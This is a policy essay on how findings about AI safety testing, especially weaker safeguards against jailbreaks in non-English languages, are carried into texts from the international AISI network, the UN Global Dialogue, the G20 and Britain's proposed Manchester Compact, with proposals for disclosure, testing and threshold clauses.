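The disclosure clause needs evidence that the information is missing and that somebody would use it. Audits of published AI scores show how little developers report. Buyers would use the information. For example, a finance ministry choosing an AI helpline could see at once whether anyone had tested the model in the ministry's language. The developer already knows the answer, so complying would take almost no effort, but a developer that had tested only in English could comply by saying so.

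The testing clause needs more evidence, because its supporters have to show that a test in English does not predict results in other languages, that a workable procedure exists, and that organisations can afford it. Korea's comparison helps with the first point, because most of the attacks that worked in only one of the two languages tested worked in Korean. The published prompts and software provide a procedure. Grading by two people takes about 70 hours per language, or 1,680 hours for the EU's 24 official languages. That is about one person's working year, not counting translation, which would be a minor expense for a large developer but a significant one for a start-up with five staff.

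The word "offer" is the clause's weak point, because models also answer in languages their makers never advertise, and a company could escape the duty by deleting a language from its website. Replacing it with "can answer in" would be worse, because covering the 1,000 or so languages that have the foundations to be included in AI systems would take about 40 working years at 70 hours each. A sensible compromise would tie the duty to how many people use the system in each language, which the company can count.

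### Why the pass mark has the weakest support

The pass mark sounds the most scientific of the four because it contains a number. The better model in the languages exercise averaged 85.1%, so it would pass by a tenth of a point. The standard error on 699 prompts at that level is about 1.4 points, so a pass by that margin would be meaningless.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Jailbreaks made up 251 of the 699 prompts, so a model that gives acceptable answers to 95% of ordinary prompts and 50% of jailbreaks would score about 79% and fail. If jailbreaks made up a tenth of the set, it would score 90.5% and pass. Neither mix can be called correct, because nobody knows how often real users in each language attempt jailbreaks.

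Scores also vary by several points depending on the testers' software and choice of judge model, and a model can pass because it fails to understand the request. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many more people are harmed at 84% than at 86%.

A relative standard, such as "no more than five points below English", would not solve these problems, because a company could meet it by making its English safeguards worse.

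A number is easier to defend as a trigger for further work than as a pass mark. Drafters could ask a developer to investigate and publish its reasons whenever one language scores more than ten points below the best. Ten is as arbitrary as a pass mark of 85, but a badly chosen trigger would waste a few weeks of work, while a badly chosen pass mark could keep a useful product from people or reassure them about a dangerous one.

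### How the Network negotiated its text

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, so that officials could consult academics and companies. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, they made Britain the coordinator and confirmed a new name and mandate centred on measurement. This narrowed the subject to one on which ten governments could hope to agree, because they could discuss how to test a model without first agreeing on how dangerous models are.

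In February 2026 UK AISI published the result as eight points of consensus and five open questions. Listing open questions helped participants agree on part of an issue while leaving the rest unresolved. For example, the usefulness of report templates became a consensus point, and their flexibility became an open question. Many international texts hide such splits behind vague wording, but readers of this list can see where agreement stops.

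The agreed list includes the language finding. Members agreed that evaluators should consider performance across languages and cultures, because safeguards "may work differently depending on where and how a system is used". They added that this "may require" multilingual evaluations. The first "may" is fair, since the exercises covered few models and showed no consistent order among languages. The second is more cautious than the evidence warrants, because an evaluator cannot learn how safeguards work in Swahili without testing in Swahili. It was probably a concession to members who did not want to commit evaluators to the expense.

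Governments had published the exercise in February 2025, so the finding took a year to reach the agreed text, even without a vote or treaty procedure to slow it down.

The members planned to meet again at the India summit in February to compare lessons and try their approaches on real cases. As coordinator, Britain led the effort to turn the list into detailed guidance, and the *Best Practice* was ready for the Seoul meeting in July. It builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards institute. Five months is quick for ten governments. Starting from one member's text saves time, but it also gives that member a lot of influence. The US had dropped out of running the joint exercises, yet American guidance helped shape the first document that followed.

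The scope narrowed along the way. The *Best Practice* leaves out safeguard testing, so it has no procedure for checking whether safeguards hold in several languages. The Network has agreed a general statement that language matters, but its detailed instructions cover other things. Its members are well placed to fill this gap because they wrote the prompts and know which translations went wrong.

### From the UN Panel's report to the co-chairs' summary

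The UN route is more open and much less technical. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire, reports that organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The UN Panel's report came out only five days before the Dialogue opened, so delegations that needed their capitals to approve their speeches had little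 time to use the findings.

Some delegates used the Panel's figures anyway. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session on safe AI, cited those for notable models and computing power to argue that the countries with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks and languages evaluators measure.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They named four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Comparing these areas with the Panel's report shows which findings governments agreed on most easily.

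| Finding in the Panel's report | Counterpart in the areas of convergence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters | "Persistent divides" in computing power, data and skills | Survived, without the figures |
| Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models | Divides in "technical and institutional capacity" | Survived, but no longer about assessing models |
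| Evidence comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings | "Linguistic" implications, in a list of six kinds | Softened |
| Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities | Opportunities "weighed against" risks | Softened almost beyond recognition |
| Developers largely design the safety tests of their own models | None | Vanished |
| Few governance instruments have any measure of their effect | None | Vanished |

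These areas are the co-chairs' account of where views were converging, so a missing finding may still have come up in the discussions. But the pattern matches the submissions, in which governments had put capacity first. The findings about unequal resources carried over best. The word "safety" does not appear in any of the four areas, although a whole session dealt with it.

The co-chairs' summary lists respect for human rights as a point of convergence, which seems to overstate agreement. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the national statements found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. Many of the states that didn't mention human rights would probably accept the phrase, but governments did not negotiate the summary,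 so nobody tested this.

### The timetable to September 2027

The next round will include a real negotiation. The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs.

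The second pair of co-chairs have a harder job than the first, who could describe agreement in their own words. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The first co-chairs conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

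The influence of the Panel's work will depend on timing. If the consultations relied on the July 2026 report, their evidence would be 14 months old by the review, which is a long time for findings about capability. A report published just before the May meeting would be more current, but negotiators would already have settled much of the text. Publication in February or March would suit them better, perhaps as a short brief on the questions they are discussing.

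The language finding has a good chance of entering the agreed text in this forum. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI technology, together with the capacity to govern it, is the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. A clause on testing in more languages fits that theme and also serves the groups that put safety first.

### Proposals for the next texts

At the Geneva session, Bogantes Zamora told delegates that the world needs a common way to prove that people apply AI principles, not more principles. Her proposal, "minimal viable interoperability", has five parts that countries would advance before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods. Countries could introduce these at their own pace, and would later move towards accepting each other's tests, audits and certificates.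 This is the proposal closest to what the evidence can support, because none of the five parts needs a threshold. Before accepting each other's certificates, however, two countries would have to get similar results from the same test.

Her fellow co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted each yearly Dialogue to measure progress against a shared baseline of good practice. In September, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The OECD (2026) likewise asked the Dialogue to build on existing work.

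*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a more ambitious roadmap, with six annexes that governments would negotiate over the first two Dialogues. One annex is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which regulators and the UN Panel would help to develop. It would include shared risk categories and "disclosure thresholds". If those thresholds only trigger a duty for developers to share information, a badly chosen number would do limited damage. The difficulty is that Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum with no new money from the UN's regular budget. The consultations on common understandings may offer a way round this, but they cover only priorities, and six annexes would be a lot to attach to a list of priorities.

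On 21 September 2026 the presidents and prime ministers of Finland, Norway and other countries issued a joint call for control of frontier models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Kenya, but not those of the US, China, Britain or France. The endorsers want UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when systems cross "defined capability thresholds", but the call defines none. Leaving them out was probably wise, since a number would have delayed the text and the evidence for one is weak, but the promise to act at a threshold cannot be carried out until somebody sets one.

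### Britain's plan and American resistance

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the leaders' summit near Miami in December 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027.

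The announcement shows how quickly confidence can change between a finding and a speech. AISI had written to Burnham the day before, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a passage from the letter. In it, the institute reported evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. Burnham read those words out to MPs and published the letter, which is good practice. But his office's press release leaves out the uncertainty and has him warning that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

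The guardrails would be worth having even if AI never learns to build its successors. Existing evidence can support clauses on incident reports and independent checks. The guardrails on stepping in and on being a force for good are aims, and nobody can yet test whether a company has met them.

Britain also has to persuade the United States, which has written a rival text, the Carolina Principles. G20 ministers endorsed the principles on 2 September 2026. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every member backed them, including China and Russia, and that they go to the G20's leaders in December for formal adoption. They are non-binding and urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes their preference for "existing sector-specific regulatory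 approaches", qualified by "where appropriate".

Those two words leave Britain some room. Within three weeks, the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, whose ministers had backed the principles, used that room to call for a possible new UN institution. The two positions are compatible on paper, because a body can set standards without regulating anyone.

President Trump seems less flexible than the text his officials drafted. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It also puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. Yet his administration wrote the Carolina Principles and secured an accord with AI companies in September. The administration evidently likes voluntary texts, as long as they create no international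 oversight.

The Armenian news site mitk.am cites a person familiar with the British government's thinking who described a worry that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House. Britain did not join the September call, although the call's central demand, human control of AI, is almost exactly what Burnham called his core principle ten weeks later.

By 4 December few people knew what form the compact would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of a Politico report. It predicts that Burnham will avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that some officials are preparing for a compact without every G20 member. The same day, King Charles appeared with Burnham and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as part of a push against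 the misuse of AI (McElroy, 2026, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*).

Britain has already started with one partner, Canada. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reproduces a joint statement in which the two governments plan to develop compatible security standards, exchange evaluation methods and explore coordinated tests. Canada signed the September call and Britain did not, so the two can evidently work on standards without agreeing on declarations. A text that begins with the two countries' shared tests would have better evidence behind it than one that begins with descriptive wording from twenty leaders, but China would have had no part in the tests or the draft.

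### Four ways a good finding can make a bad norm

Thresholds go out of date quickly. Suppose that in January 2025 drafters had chosen a score of 50% on FrontierMath as a sign of a distant and worrying level of ability. Models passed that score within 18 months, probably before governments would have agreed on what to do about it. Drafters can put the numbers in an annex that a technical group revises every few months, as long as governments trust the group. They can also avoid fixed scores and refer to the best freely available model at the time, though such a norm would allow more danger every year.

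Developers also optimize for tests. If the testing clause named the Network's public prompts, a company could train on them, so the clause should name the method and let native speakers write new questions for each round. The pass mark would create a worse incentive, because the cheapest way to comply in a small language is to stop serving it. Its speakers would then turn to an open-weight model that no company is responsible for.

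False precision is harder to spot because it looks like rigour. If a drafter writes "85.1%" into a preamble, readers can't tell that the figure came from one model, one run per language and a particular mix of prompts. "Safeguards were weaker in most of the languages tested against jailbreaks" is less precise but more useful, because a second team would be likely to find the same thing. If a text must include a figure, it should also give the range and the date of the test.

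Governments can also use science as cover for delay. At the meeting that endorsed the Carolina Principles, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. That rule is reasonable for harms that appear quickly and can be put right, but for harms that take years to document, it means waiting until the damage is done. Companies that hold the relevant data can lengthen the wait by not sharing it. At the UN, a reluctant government can always suggest waiting for the Panel's next report, the next Dialogue or the 2027 review.

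Sometimes the request for more evidence is justified, as it is for the pass mark. A drafter can tell sincere requests from excuses by asking what evidence would be enough and writing the answer into the text: "Participating institutes will repeat the languages exercise on current models by March 2028. If, in at least half of the languages, the jailbreak success rate is at least ten percentage points higher than in English, participants will adopt the testing clause." The ten-point threshold is arbitrary, and a government could have good reasons to refuse the condition, such as the cost to its companies. But it would have to give those reasons, because it could no longer object that the evidence was incomplete.
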